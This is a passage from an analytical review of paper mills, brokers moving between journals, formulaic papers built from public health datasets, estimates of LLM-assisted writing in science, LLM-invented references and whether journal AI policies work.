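Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, points out in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that the researchers could use PLOS partly because it names its editors and lets anyone download its articles in bulk. A journal that keeps its editors' names private can't be analyzed this way, so PLOS ONE's appearance in the study doesn't show that it is worse than its rivals. Hoch adds that PLOS had expanded its ethics team and now screens papers, authors and editors before publication.

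Hindawi, an open-access publisher owned by Wiley, also named its editors. Across the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised articles, Richardson and colleagues found 53 editors who had accepted an unusually high number of papers that were later retracted. Six of them did so at more than one journal. Wiley later retracted thousands of Hindawi articles, Web of Science dropped a batch of its journals in 2023, and Wiley retired the Hindawi brand.

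Hindawi's collapse should have been a very good test of displacement, because a major outlet for mill papers closed within a short time, but Richardson and colleagues did not trace where its suppliers went. The cases of the six editors show at least that one person can make several journals vulnerable and that retracting papers doesn't by itself remove such people from other editorial boards.

### A broker that replaced its journals

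The best evidence on movement comes from the website of the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian broker that sells conferences, thesis writing and publication. The site lists journals in which ARDA can guarantee to place an article. Richardson and colleagues used Internet Archive copies of the site to reconstruct how the list changed. It grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 different journals appeared on it over that period, including 17 suspected hijacked journals.

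Scopus indexed 39 of the journals that ARDA listed in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33.3%), compared with 147 (0.5%) of all 27,197 Scopus journals publishing that year. In May 2021, ARDA responded by removing from its list a group of journals that Scopus had deindexed in 2020 or 2021, and it then added new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this journal hopping. Richardson writes in a blog post, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), that ARDA often replaced a journal as soon as a database dropped it.

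Nobody seems to have been checking what these journals published. The researchers downloaded the complete archives of five of them, more than 20,000 documents, and found that the share of articles outside a journal's stated subject ranged from 34% to 98.7%. For example, a journal on HIV care had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

The ARDA evidence has two strengths that most evidence on misuse lacks. It comes from the offender, so it doesn't depend on what journals detected, and it covers the same offender before and after the sanction. But ARDA's list grew about sixfold over the period, so new journals would have appeared on it even if Scopus had never dropped any. The researchers know the year of each deindexing but not the exact date, and Scopus can backdate the decision. The list is also an advertisement from a single business, and it doesn't show how many papers went to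 each journal.

Even if ARDA did move, its move doesn't fit the hypothesis, which predicts that strong journals tighten their checks and push brokers down to weaker ones. ARDA moved after a database delisted a weak journal, and it found another willing journal that was still listed. The study doesn't measure whether the replacements were weaker than the old journals, equally weak or a little stronger. So ARDA's case supports the claim that brokers move when an outlet loses its value, but it is much weaker evidence that they move to journals less able to enforce rules.

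Deindexing also happens too rarely to be much of a threat. Web of Science and Scopus each drop around a hundred journals a year, and about ten times as many journals carry suspected mill papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a publication database. The team projects that only about a quarter of such papers will ever be retracted and that a tenth will ever be in a deindexed journal. In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment is low, and the punishment falls mostly on the journal, while the broker loses one journal from its list.

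Meanwhile the number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. The researchers fitted these trends to papers published up to about 2020 and extrapolated from there. They acknowledge that part of the rise may come from people looking harder, since they could count only reported fraud.

Little of this involved LLMs. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ARDA had kept more than 70 journals on its list for over a year. Its record therefore shows how the trade in papers worked before AI made manuscripts easy to produce.

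### Papers from open health data

Since then the clearest growth has been in papers that reuse free health data. The most common source is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. The latest release has more than 700 variables, which form over 240,000 pairs. Each pair could be the subject of a paper on whether the two variables are associated, and existing software can extract the data and run the analysis.

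Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched ten years of literature and found 341 NHANES papers that tie a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Many of the findings are probably wrong. Of 28 papers that each reported a significant link between a factor and depression, only 13 of the links remained significant after the team corrected for the number of links tested.

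Suchak and colleagues suspect the use of AI-assisted workflows, including by paper mills, but they infer this from how quickly the papers appeared and how similar they are. The timing fits only roughly, because the jump from four papers to 33 came in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. China's share of first authors had also risen by then, from 2 of 25 between 2014 and 2020 to 292 of 316 between 2021 and 2024. LLMs probably sped up a business that was already growing.

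An experiment by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, shows more clearly how easily they could do so. The team had LLMs rewrite published NHANES papers into three new manuscripts, changing the wording and adjusting the numbers as if the data came from slightly different survey years. Each took about two hours, including manual correction. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of any manuscript to any single source, which is within the range that publishers treat as normal. The team did not submit the manuscripts to a journal, so the experiment did not test whether editors would catch them.

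The same team looked for real papers that repeated each other by testing the same factor against the same condition in the same national population. It found 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Within one year, six papers reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and the same measure of diet and lifestyle. Some authors may honestly have missed a rival's paper, but it is hard to believe that such oversights became 17 times more common in two years.

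If mills wear out one dataset and then move to the next, as ARDA did with journals, papers on the old dataset should fall as papers on the new one rise. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, provide the best data for checking this. They counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets, used the counts for 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years, and looked for datasets whose 2025 total exceeded the forecast by more than chance would explain. Nine did, and the titles of the papers mentioning them had also become more formulaic. There were 23,005 such papers in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted.

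The researchers date the acceleration for six of the nine:

| Dataset | Main acceleration | 2025 papers relative to 2022 | Country behind the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 2023 | 2.4 times | China |
| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | 2023 | 5.5 times | China |
| Global Burden of Disease | 2023 | 3.2 times | China |
| FAERS (US reports of drug side effects) | 2024 | 5.6 times | China |
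| TriNetX (patient records) | 2025 | 8.0 times | United States |
| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | 2025 | 17.4 times | Pakistan |

Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that anyone was abandoning the older datasets as use of the newer ones grew rapidly, which looks like general growth rather than displacement.

Totals can hide movement, though, because the NHANES total would not fall if a mill left for CDC WONDER and a newcomer took its place. Paper counts did fall for some datasets outside the nine. Papers on the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour data, fell to 0.8 times their 2022 number. Spick and colleagues don't link that fall to the rises elsewhere, and researchers may have lost interest.

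The excess also isn't a count of fraudulent papers. Some datasets released new material, which is a good reason to publish more, and the researchers can't distinguish a mill's papers from weak ones that individuals wrote with an LLM. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied the FAERS papers, told Retraction Watch that they were useless but not fake, then added "Probably". A formulaic paper by its real authors may break no rule, in which case it is waste rather than misuse, and requiring authors to disclose AI use wouldn't stop it.

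The growth in papers using the TriNetX database suggests that this problem isn't limited to poor institutions. Only universities, drug companies and large hospitals with a licence can use the database. TriNetX papers by US authors rose from 205 in 2022 to 1,309 in 2025. Many were aimed at conferences, and production centred on medical schools. Spick and colleagues conclude that demand for mass-produced papers isn't confined to the Global South.

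The likely cause is that junior doctors use CDC WONDER papers to strengthen applications for US medical training posts and visas, as Maupin, Suchak and colleagues suggest in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a preprint posted in January 2026. The number of these papers rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025, and their average number of authors rose from two to eight. In a random sample of 40, all used the same statistical method and had essentially identical limitations sections, though the author lists were completely different. Many papers had mostly authors from Pakistan or India and a few from British or American institutions. Honest collaboration could explain some of these patterns, but probably not the near-identical limitations sections.

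Doctors in China also appear to be under strong pressure to publish. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey in the southwest of the country in which 46.7% of medical residents reported buying or selling papers, writing papers for others, or letting others write theirs. A hospital that counts publications can create demand for paper mills even if it is rich and would punish any fabricator it caught.

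### Are the receiving journals weak?

We can't tell from the growth in papers or their origin whether they collect at journals with weak governance. Maupin and colleagues' study of redundant NHANES papers comes closest to answering this. They applied the same definition to every paper they found, so the result doesn't depend on how hard each journal looks for problems. The 411 redundant papers appeared in 112 journals, but five journals published 44% of them. Frontiers, a big open-access publisher, accepted 29%. On 29 occasions, its journal *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a repeat of a pairing it had already covered.

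This looks like concentration, but the researchers didn't know how many NHANES manuscripts each journal received, so they couldn't calculate what share each one accepted. Frontiers does screen submissions, and its staff reject about 45% of manuscripts before peer review, according to its page *Research integrity*. The search also covered only PubMed, a medical database that leaves out many predatory journals, so the results can't be used to compare journals with moderate capacity to write and enforce rules with those that have the least. Whether AI-written text is concentrated in low-ranked journals is a separate question that requires methods for analyzing the prose.

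Belonging to a large, wealthy publisher didn't protect journals. Of the 341 formulaic papers that Suchak and colleagues found, over half were in journals from Frontiers, BioMed Central and Springer. The average impact factor was 3.6, which means these journals' recent articles were each cited a few times a year. This fits the idea that paper mills target journals that are weak but still count. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared duplicated images and found a similar pattern. The largest shares were at Springer Nature, Spandidos, Wiley and Elsevier, and papers that shared images tended to appear at the same publisher at around the same time, as if someone had submitted them in batches.

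Uneven scrutiny could still distort findings like these. Richardson and colleagues tried to allow for it in six closely related topics in RNA biology by using published corrections to gauge how closely people reread each literature. Corrections ran at 1.5% to 2.5% in all six, while retractions ranged from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to around 4% for some cancer topics. The comparison helps, but volunteers who hunt for faked images have concentrated on certain kinds of cancer paper, and a correction rate doesn't measure that attention. Running one screen over every paper is a better approach. Lacsina (2026) reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a recent tool flagged about 250,000 cancer studies for signs linked to paper mills, though a flag is a reason to look at a paper and doesn't prove fraud.

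### After the publishers tightened

Restrictions that publishers introduced in 2024 and 2025 are the closest thing yet to an experiment on whether paper mills move elsewhere in the AI era. In July 2024 Frontiers introduced a rule for studies using Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic differences to infer causes. In May 2025 it began to require independent validation for every study based on a health dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). That year PLOS also tightened its standards for such studies, including checks on the research question and the age of the dataset.

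The effect was large at the journals concerned. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, quote the editor-in-chief of *PLOS ONE* as saying that the journal now rejects 94% of these papers, up from 40%. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 FAERS papers in 2024. It rejected 739 from July 2024 to September 2025, and had published only 9 since the new guidelines took effect.

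A third journal, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, published 174 FAERS studies of one standard type in 2024, nearly 60% of its output. It added staff time for screening and was rejecting over 80% of such submissions, but its publisher, Taylor & Francis, told Retraction Watch that the volume was still hard to manage. In July 2025 the journal stopped considering these studies unless its editors had invited them. The model of overloaded checkers predicts this kind of trouble, but the journal responded by restricting submissions rather than letting more papers through.

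Nobody appears to have measured where the rejected papers went. Maupin and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the restrictions "may have diverted" low-quality submissions rather than reduced them, but they gave no count. In their preprint, they suggest that the PLOS and Frontiers rules pushed mills to find other data, which might explain the surge in CDC WONDER papers in 2025, but they didn't test this.

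The idea that paper mills moved from NHANES to CDC WONDER has problems. The formulaic NHANES papers came overwhelmingly from China, while the growth in CDC WONDER papers involved authors from Pakistan, India and the United States, so mills that moved would have changed most of their customers at the same time. TriNetX, where growth also accelerated in 2025, is a rough comparison. Papers using it rose eightfold, although a licensed database used by American medical schools is an unlikely place for a mill to go after Frontiers turns it away. General growth would explain both rises without any mills having moved.

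The 2025 totals are also hard to interpret. A paper usually takes months to get from submission to print, so many of the papers published in 2025 must have been submitted before the new rules existed. By mid-September 2025, FAERS papers had already passed their 2024 total of about 600, even though *Frontiers in Pharmacology* had been rejecting them in bulk. Perhaps other journals took the rejected manuscripts, or perhaps more people were writing new ones. The 2026 totals will be more informative if someone compares journals that tightened their rules with journals that didn't.

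Publishers could settle this question with records they already have. Each rejected NHANES manuscript pairs a specific factor with a specific condition over specific survey years. An LLM can reword the text enough to evade a plagiarism checker, but changing the pairing would make it a different paper. Frontiers could search later issues of other journals for the pairings in its rejected submissions, as Maupin and colleagues did for published papers. Common pairings would produce some false matches, because several teams may have written the same paper independently, so matching author names would help. The researchers also propose that publishers share a register of submissions in these areas, which would let them track manuscripts between journals in real time.

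Such a study should also count the rejected papers that are never published elsewhere. Some of the 739 rejected manuscripts were probably honest work, and Ide and Nakayama worry that a 94% rejection rate may shut out exploratory research as well as mass-produced papers. If honest authors give up and mills submit to the next journal, the rules will have removed honest papers rather than the mills' papers.

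Controls on the datasets themselves would leave paper mills less room to move, because their papers use the same data whichever journal they are sent to. Spick and colleagues want some datasets to require approved access or advance registration of the planned analysis, though the example of TriNetX, which already requires a licence, shows that restricted access alone won't stop mass production. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which runs NHANES, has no such plan. It notes that the law requires federal data to be public by default, and leaves the integrity of the resulting papers to the analysts and the journals that publish them (NCHS, 2026).

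## Is AI-written research concentrated in predatory journals and lower-ranked institutions?

The broadest study of AI-assisted writing in published papers found higher rates at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and higher at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. For the study, *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto analysed the full text of 7.3 million articles that Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLOS published between 2020 and 2025. Siler estimates that LLMs influenced 57% of the articles published in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

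This apparent concentration in places with less governance capacity is in LLM use, which is not misconduct in itself. Journals generally let authors polish their prose with an LLM, and the people who benefit most are researchers working in a second language, who are not spread evenly across universities and publishers. So whether the pattern supports the hypothesis depends on how much of the 57% is misuse.

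### Estimating AI text

The simplest method tracks words that LLMs overuse. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that "delve" had become about 1,500% more common in scholarly databases and "underscore" about 1,000% more common.

The harder step is to turn the rise of a word into a share of papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, do it as follows. Let q be the share of papers that contain the word, h the share that would contain it if LLMs did not exist, m the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it, and a the share of all papers that an LLM helped to write. Then

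q = (1 − a) × h + a × m, so a = (q − h) / (m − h)

The researchers can count the share of abstracts that use a given word (q), and they estimate the share of unassisted abstracts that use it (h) by extending the word's 2018–2022 trend. They cannot count the share of AI-assisted abstracts that use it, because nobody knows which papers had help. But that share cannot be more than 1, so at least (q − h) / (1 − h) of all abstracts had help. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of those abstracts therefore had help. If only 60% of assisted abstracts used the word, a figure invented for illustration, the share would be 0.17 / (0.60 − 0.33), or 63%.

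Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for any of a large set of such words. Nearly every assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. On full papers, the method gives a share of 77% for 2025 and 89% for December of that year. Older studies reported only the gap, q − h, which is always too low. They put the share for 2024 at 12% to 16%, compared with 52% from Holzwarth and colleagues. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's 57% is also too low, because Siler's method assumes that human and LLM writing use the marker words at rates that never overlap.

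The weak point is h, because nobody can observe how scientists would write today if ChatGPT had never appeared. The paper *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* says that "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it" (quoted in telescoper, 2026, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*). Some researchers may have picked up "delve" from reading LLM prose, which inflates the estimates, and others now avoid it, which lowers them.

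Researchers can estimate the share of LLM text in a set of papers directly by having an LLM write text, measuring how often each word appears in it and in human text, and finding the mix of the two that best matches the papers. Suppose a word appears in 10% of human abstracts, 50% of LLM abstracts and 18% of the abstracts under study. The best fit is then 20% LLM text. But if LLMs use the word in only 30% of abstracts when prompted the way scientists really prompt them, the right answer is 40%. This problem is serious in practice, as two teams that applied the method to computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%. Liang, Manning, Zou and co-workers (2025) applied it to 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and estimated up to 22% in computer science and up to 9% in the Nature group's journals.

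Unlike both of these methods, which only describe a body of papers as a whole, a trained detector can flag individual papers. It is a neural network that has learned to tell human from AI passages. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), Richard She ran a commercial detector called Pangram on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals. Of 5,077 papers from 2025, 12.4% had at least one passage that Pangram classed as AI-written.

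In tests with known answers, the detector flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. When three leading LLMs rewrote the abstract, introduction or discussion of ten human papers, it caught every rewritten section. It fully caught only seven in ten abstracts from a then-new version of ChatGPT, so detectors always lag somewhat behind the newest models. The detector also tends to miss AI drafts that authors have reworked. Many 2025 papers got middling scores, which Richard She takes as a sign of such reworking.

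| | Papers from 2025 | What counts as AI writing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers in PubMed Central | Any excess of LLM-associated words in the paper | 77% |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers | A raised rate of LLM-associated words | 57% |
| Richard She | 13 well-known biomedical journals | At least one passage that a detector classes as AI-written | 12.4% |

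The three figures seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. An author who uses an LLM to fix the grammar of a discussion section will probably be counted in the first row but may not be counted in the last. The figures also cover different journals, and the journals behind Richard She's figure are more selective than most.

Andrew Gray of University College London says in Wang (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report on the 89% estimate, that no method can distinguish papers an LLM wrote from papers it only tidied up. Gray adds that journals therefore have no easy way to screen out low-quality AI papers, because all papers that have been through an LLM end up with similar wording.

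### Lower-ranked programmes, less selective journals

The evidence on universities is fairly good. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran the AI detector Pangram on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people, nearly everyone who has earned a science or engineering PhD in the United States since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of dissertations filed in 2026. AI writing was more common at lower-ranked programmes.

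The total number of dissertations is known and the same test was applied to all of them, which avoids detection bias. But a programme's rank is a poor measure of its ability to write and enforce rules. Gross and colleagues could identify few universities with an AI policy that explicitly covers dissertations, so stricter written rules are unlikely to explain the lower rate at top-ranked programmes. Closer supervision might explain it, or students there may find writing easier.

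The evidence on publishers is similar. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 21% of 2024 abstracts at MDPI and 20% at Frontiers were written with LLM help, compared with about 14% across PubMed. The minimum was also 20% at *Cureus*, a Springer Nature journal with a simplified review process. The team used the same words to detect LLM use at every publisher, so the comparison is more reliable than the individual estimates.

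Richard She found very little AI text in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. It usually appeared in the closing paragraphs, such as those on a study's limitations. Most of the papers with AI passages came from two high-volume journals, but each had published more than 1,000 of the papers in the sample, so they would have had the most flagged papers even if their rate of AI use were ordinary. Stricter editors could explain why the top journals have so little, but authors probably also rewrite more carefully when submitting to *Nature*.

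Finance shows a similar pattern. A study of 41,489 articles in 34 finance journals, led by Thomas Walther of Utrecht University, found LLM-associated words more often in lower-ranked journals, according to Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research*. *Linguistic shifts in dental scientific writing in the large language model era* found no such pattern in dentistry. Marker words rose by 41% across 2,770 abstracts, about equally at journals with high and low impact factors. However, the study covered only six journals, all major, so it had little chance of finding a difference between strong and weak journals.

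### The language objection

Differences between countries are much larger than any of these. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLMs helped with 37% of the 2025 papers whose first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country, and 72% of the rest. South Korea was highest at 85%, followed by China at 82% and Taiwan at 80%. Britain was at 28%. Richard She's detector gives lower figures in the same order, with AI passages in 32% of papers from South Korea, 26% from China and 7.4% from the United States.

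The estimates for South Korea and Taiwan fit the hypothesis poorly. Both are rich, have well-funded universities, and are unlikely candidates for the places least able to enforce rules, yet in the same estimates they are above India (69%), Turkey (67%) and Brazil (63%). Language explains that order better than governance does, but not completely. Japan is at only 55%, although Japanese researchers have at least as much reason to want help with English as Brazilian researchers do.

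The estimates for English-speaking countries are also less certain, because researchers there already used the marker words often. In Britain, 91% of papers contained at least one in 2022, and 95% did by 2025. If the 2025 share would have been 93% without LLMs, the formula gives (95 − 93) / (100 − 93), or 29%. A baseline of 92% gives 38%, and 94% gives 17%. Changing the baseline by one point therefore changes the British estimate by about ten points. It changes China's by only about one, because the words were rarer there. Baseline errors of this size are far too small to account for the gap between the two countries, but they could explain why Britain is a few points below Australia.

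Differences in authors' native language could produce Siler's pattern even if governance had no effect. Suppose that 30% of native English speakers and 70% of everyone else use an LLM to write, regardless of where they work. At an elite university where 20% of authors are non-native speakers, the rate would be 38%. At a lower-ranked one where 60% are, it would be 54%. The 16-point gap would look like an effect of rank, but it would come entirely from language. A fair test would compare native speakers across the two universities, and non-native speakers separately.

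Using AI for help with writing is also not against the rules in most places. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* describes a consensus in scholarly publishing that an LLM cannot be an author but may be used to improve a text's readability. A researcher who uses one this way gets help that a richer colleague might pay a human editor for.

The objection weakens in a couple of places. Gross and colleagues compared graduates of the same programme in the same year and found that those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. The pattern was strongest among students of American origin, who presumably had the least need for help with English. Their use of AI may mean they put less effort into the dissertation, or just that people bound for industry have other priorities in their last months, but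 neither would be fraud.

Richard She found six papers in the 2025 sample that appeared to be entirely AI-generated. None disclosed this, although the journals required it. She looked up 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors, and only two were fully human-written. Heavy undisclosed use seems to be a habit of particular laboratories. But six papers in 5,077 is a tiny number, and failing to disclose is too common in general to be much use in identifying which institutions are weak. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use, while 29% contained AI writing.

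The country differences probably don't come from Pangram mistaking the prose of non-native speakers for AI text, as some earlier detectors did. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 papers from 2021, whose authors also wrote in second languages. With no false alarms in 1,000 papers, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, which is far too low to account for the 26% in China.

### References to papers that do not exist

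A better measure of misuse would detect something that no honest author does on purpose, in any language. LLMs sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors, which a researcher who had looked up each reference would not include. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers social science and law) and a sample of journal articles in PubMed Central.

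The team searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, used an LLM to remove items such as news stories and to repair badly parsed titles, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Even before LLMs, some references failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only failures above that earlier rate. This gave an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. The estimate is probably low, because a real title with the wrong authors counts as a match.

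By August 2025, 1.91% of references on SSRN were invented, compared with 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Much of the gap may come from SSRN's subjects, because the social sciences and computer science had the highest rates of all fields. Weaker checking alone may not explain it, since bioRxiv also posts papers before peer review and has a slightly lower rate than the journals.

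Papers that cite invented references tend to have inexperienced authors. Their last authors had 73% fewer earlier publications than those of comparable papers on SSRN, 62% fewer on arXiv and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Invented references were also more common in papers by one person or a small team than in papers by large teams. This fits the idea of a missing guardian quite well, since a solo author has no co-author who might notice an odd reference. But Zhao and colleagues did not break the results down by university or country, so they can't show whether the inexperienced authors work at weak institutions.

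They also report that these authors roughly doubled their arXiv output relative to their peers. Part of that increase may be an artefact of the method. Anyone who wrote ten papers in 2025 had ten chances to include an invented reference, so the search will tend to find people in their busiest year. Bergeaud, Bosquet and Renault made a similar criticism of an earlier study that shares several authors with this one. According to Université Paris-Saclay's summary of their reply, the earlier method would show productivity rising after researchers adopt LLMs even if LLMs had no effect.

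Zhao and colleagues sorted the PubMed Central journals into ten groups by scientific impact. The rate of invented references was markedly higher in the lowest group and markedly lower in the highest. In the eight groups between them, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. This is a capacity gradient of a sort, but it appears only at the two ends. Most journals are in the middle, where higher impact made little difference to the rate.

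Existing checks catch some invented references. On arXiv, where volunteer moderators and automated tools screen submissions, rejected manuscripts had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but about 79% of invented references still got through. Peer review caught a smaller share. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and 85% of the invented references were still there.

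Another team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited something that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Zhao and colleagues also found growth, but at a higher level. In their PubMed Central sample, the share of papers in which a small part of the references could not be matched rose by 1.4 percentage points over the period, or about one paper in 70. Topaz's team left out references that had no PubMed identifier, and it checked how many of its hits were right but not how many cases it missed, as Practical Neurology reports. Both choices lower its figure.

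Even an invented reference doesn't prove fraud. Topaz's team lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes but cannot tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues think carelessness is the main cause, because most of the affected papers have a few invented references among many real ones. Papers in which at least half the references are invented have barely increased outside SSRN, whereas a paper mill that let an LLM write whole reference lists would produce more of them. Counting invented references therefore identifies authors who don't check their work. This is closer to measuring misuse than counting uses of "delve", but it doesn't detect fabricated data.

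### Predatory journals

None of these large studies covers much predatory publishing. Siler covered four big publishers, and Richard She chose 13 well-known journals. The three journals with the most papers in the PubMed Central data are *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLOS ONE*, all of which check what they publish, though imperfectly. MDPI and Frontiers score high on marker words, but Frontiers screens its submissions, so it is a poor example of a publisher without checks. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing strong journals with ones that have almost no governance, and these studies mostly lack that comparison.

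Predatory journals probably contain a lot of AI text. A journal that prints whatever arrives does nothing to discourage authors from submitting unedited LLM output, and the lowest group of PubMed Central journals already has the most invented references. Unlike an ordinary publisher, a predatory one also has a reason to generate articles itself, to make a new journal look established to the authors it hopes to charge. It could invent the bylines or use the names of real professors. In that case the publisher commits the misconduct, and rules on authors' use of AI would not apply.

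One reason to doubt this concentration is that many predatory journals don't count toward promotion. The most elaborate AI-assisted fraud may therefore appear in listed journals with poor checks, while unlisted ones fill with low-effort text that hardly anyone reads.

Testing this would not be very expensive. Someone could download the archives of such journals, as the team that traced ARDA's list did, and run the reference check on them and on a random sample of ordinary journals in the same fields.

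### Leading AI conferences

AI misuse also occurs at the top AI conferences, so it isn't limited to places with the weakest governance. These conferences have money, prestige and reviewers who know well that LLMs invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference. Half of these were at EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 of them to its main programme or to Findings, its second tier.

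Invented references also appear in papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 such references in 53 papers from the 2025 meeting. Two-thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had errors in several places, such as the authors and the year, so a reader who looked any of them up would have noticed.

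The 53 NeurIPS papers with faulty references are a small share of the thousands accepted each year, and computer scientists have more opportunities to make this error because they use LLMs more than most researchers. These cases don't show that leading conferences are worse than weak journals, but they do show that expertise doesn't help much unless someone checks the references, a dull task that reviewers have never been asked to do. An automated check against a database would catch most of these errors, and a small journal could run it too.

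Reviewers have also begun using LLMs to write their reviews. Richard She cites an analysis of conference reviews in which the estimated share written by LLMs rose sharply as the deadline approached. The American Association for Cancer Research used Pangram to check for LLM text and found it in both manuscripts and peer-review reports. Most of it was undisclosed.

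## Do rules on AI use work without enforcement?

A journal can write an AI policy in an afternoon by copying another journal's, but checking whether authors follow it takes staff time on every submission. If written rules restrain misuse by themselves, a template is an easy way to help institutions that have none. If rules work only where someone checks, a template will change very little, and the gap in misuse between strong and weak institutions will stay wide even after all of them have a policy.

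### Journals that ask authors to disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the AI policies of 5,114 journals. They used the same word-frequency method as Liang and colleagues to estimate the amount of AI writing in the 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure.

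AI writing rose steeply from 2023, at about the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy. This held across fields and groups of countries, and three other ways of detecting AI text gave similar trends.

The parallel growth doesn't show that authors broke the rules, because nearly all the policies allow AI writing. There is no reason to expect less AI use at a journal that permits it and asks authors to mention it. Testing whether bans work would require looking at the journals that have one, and He and Bu had only 27 of these, too few to analyse separately.

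Disclosure is a fairer test. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. Asking for disclosure therefore doesn't seem to have increased it, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

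The study shows that rules did little at journals in the top quarter of their fields by impact factor. It included no lower-ranked journals, so it can't show whether AI misuse is worse at those journals or whether a rule would help there.

He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy. Suppose a policy cut AI writing from 20% of a journal's papers to 16%. If three-quarters of the sampled papers predated the policy, the journal's average would be 19%, and the real effect would look like noise next to 20% at a journal without a policy. Many of the comparison journals also soon adopted policies. When He and Bu collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of them had previously had no policy.

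PNAS, which published the study, later printed a critical letter by Y. Wang, *Policy snapshots cannot establish journal AI-policy failure* (2026). Wang objected to the missing dates, to the delay between submission and publication, and to the way the study measured disclosure. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answered that they had acknowledged most of these problems and had never tried to estimate what a policy does to a given journal. They claimed that current policies, taken together, had produced neither restraint nor openness.

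Wang is right about causation, and a title about policies failing to curb something invites a causal reading. The narrower claim still holds, because it depends only on the observation that AI writing grew and disclosure stayed rare.

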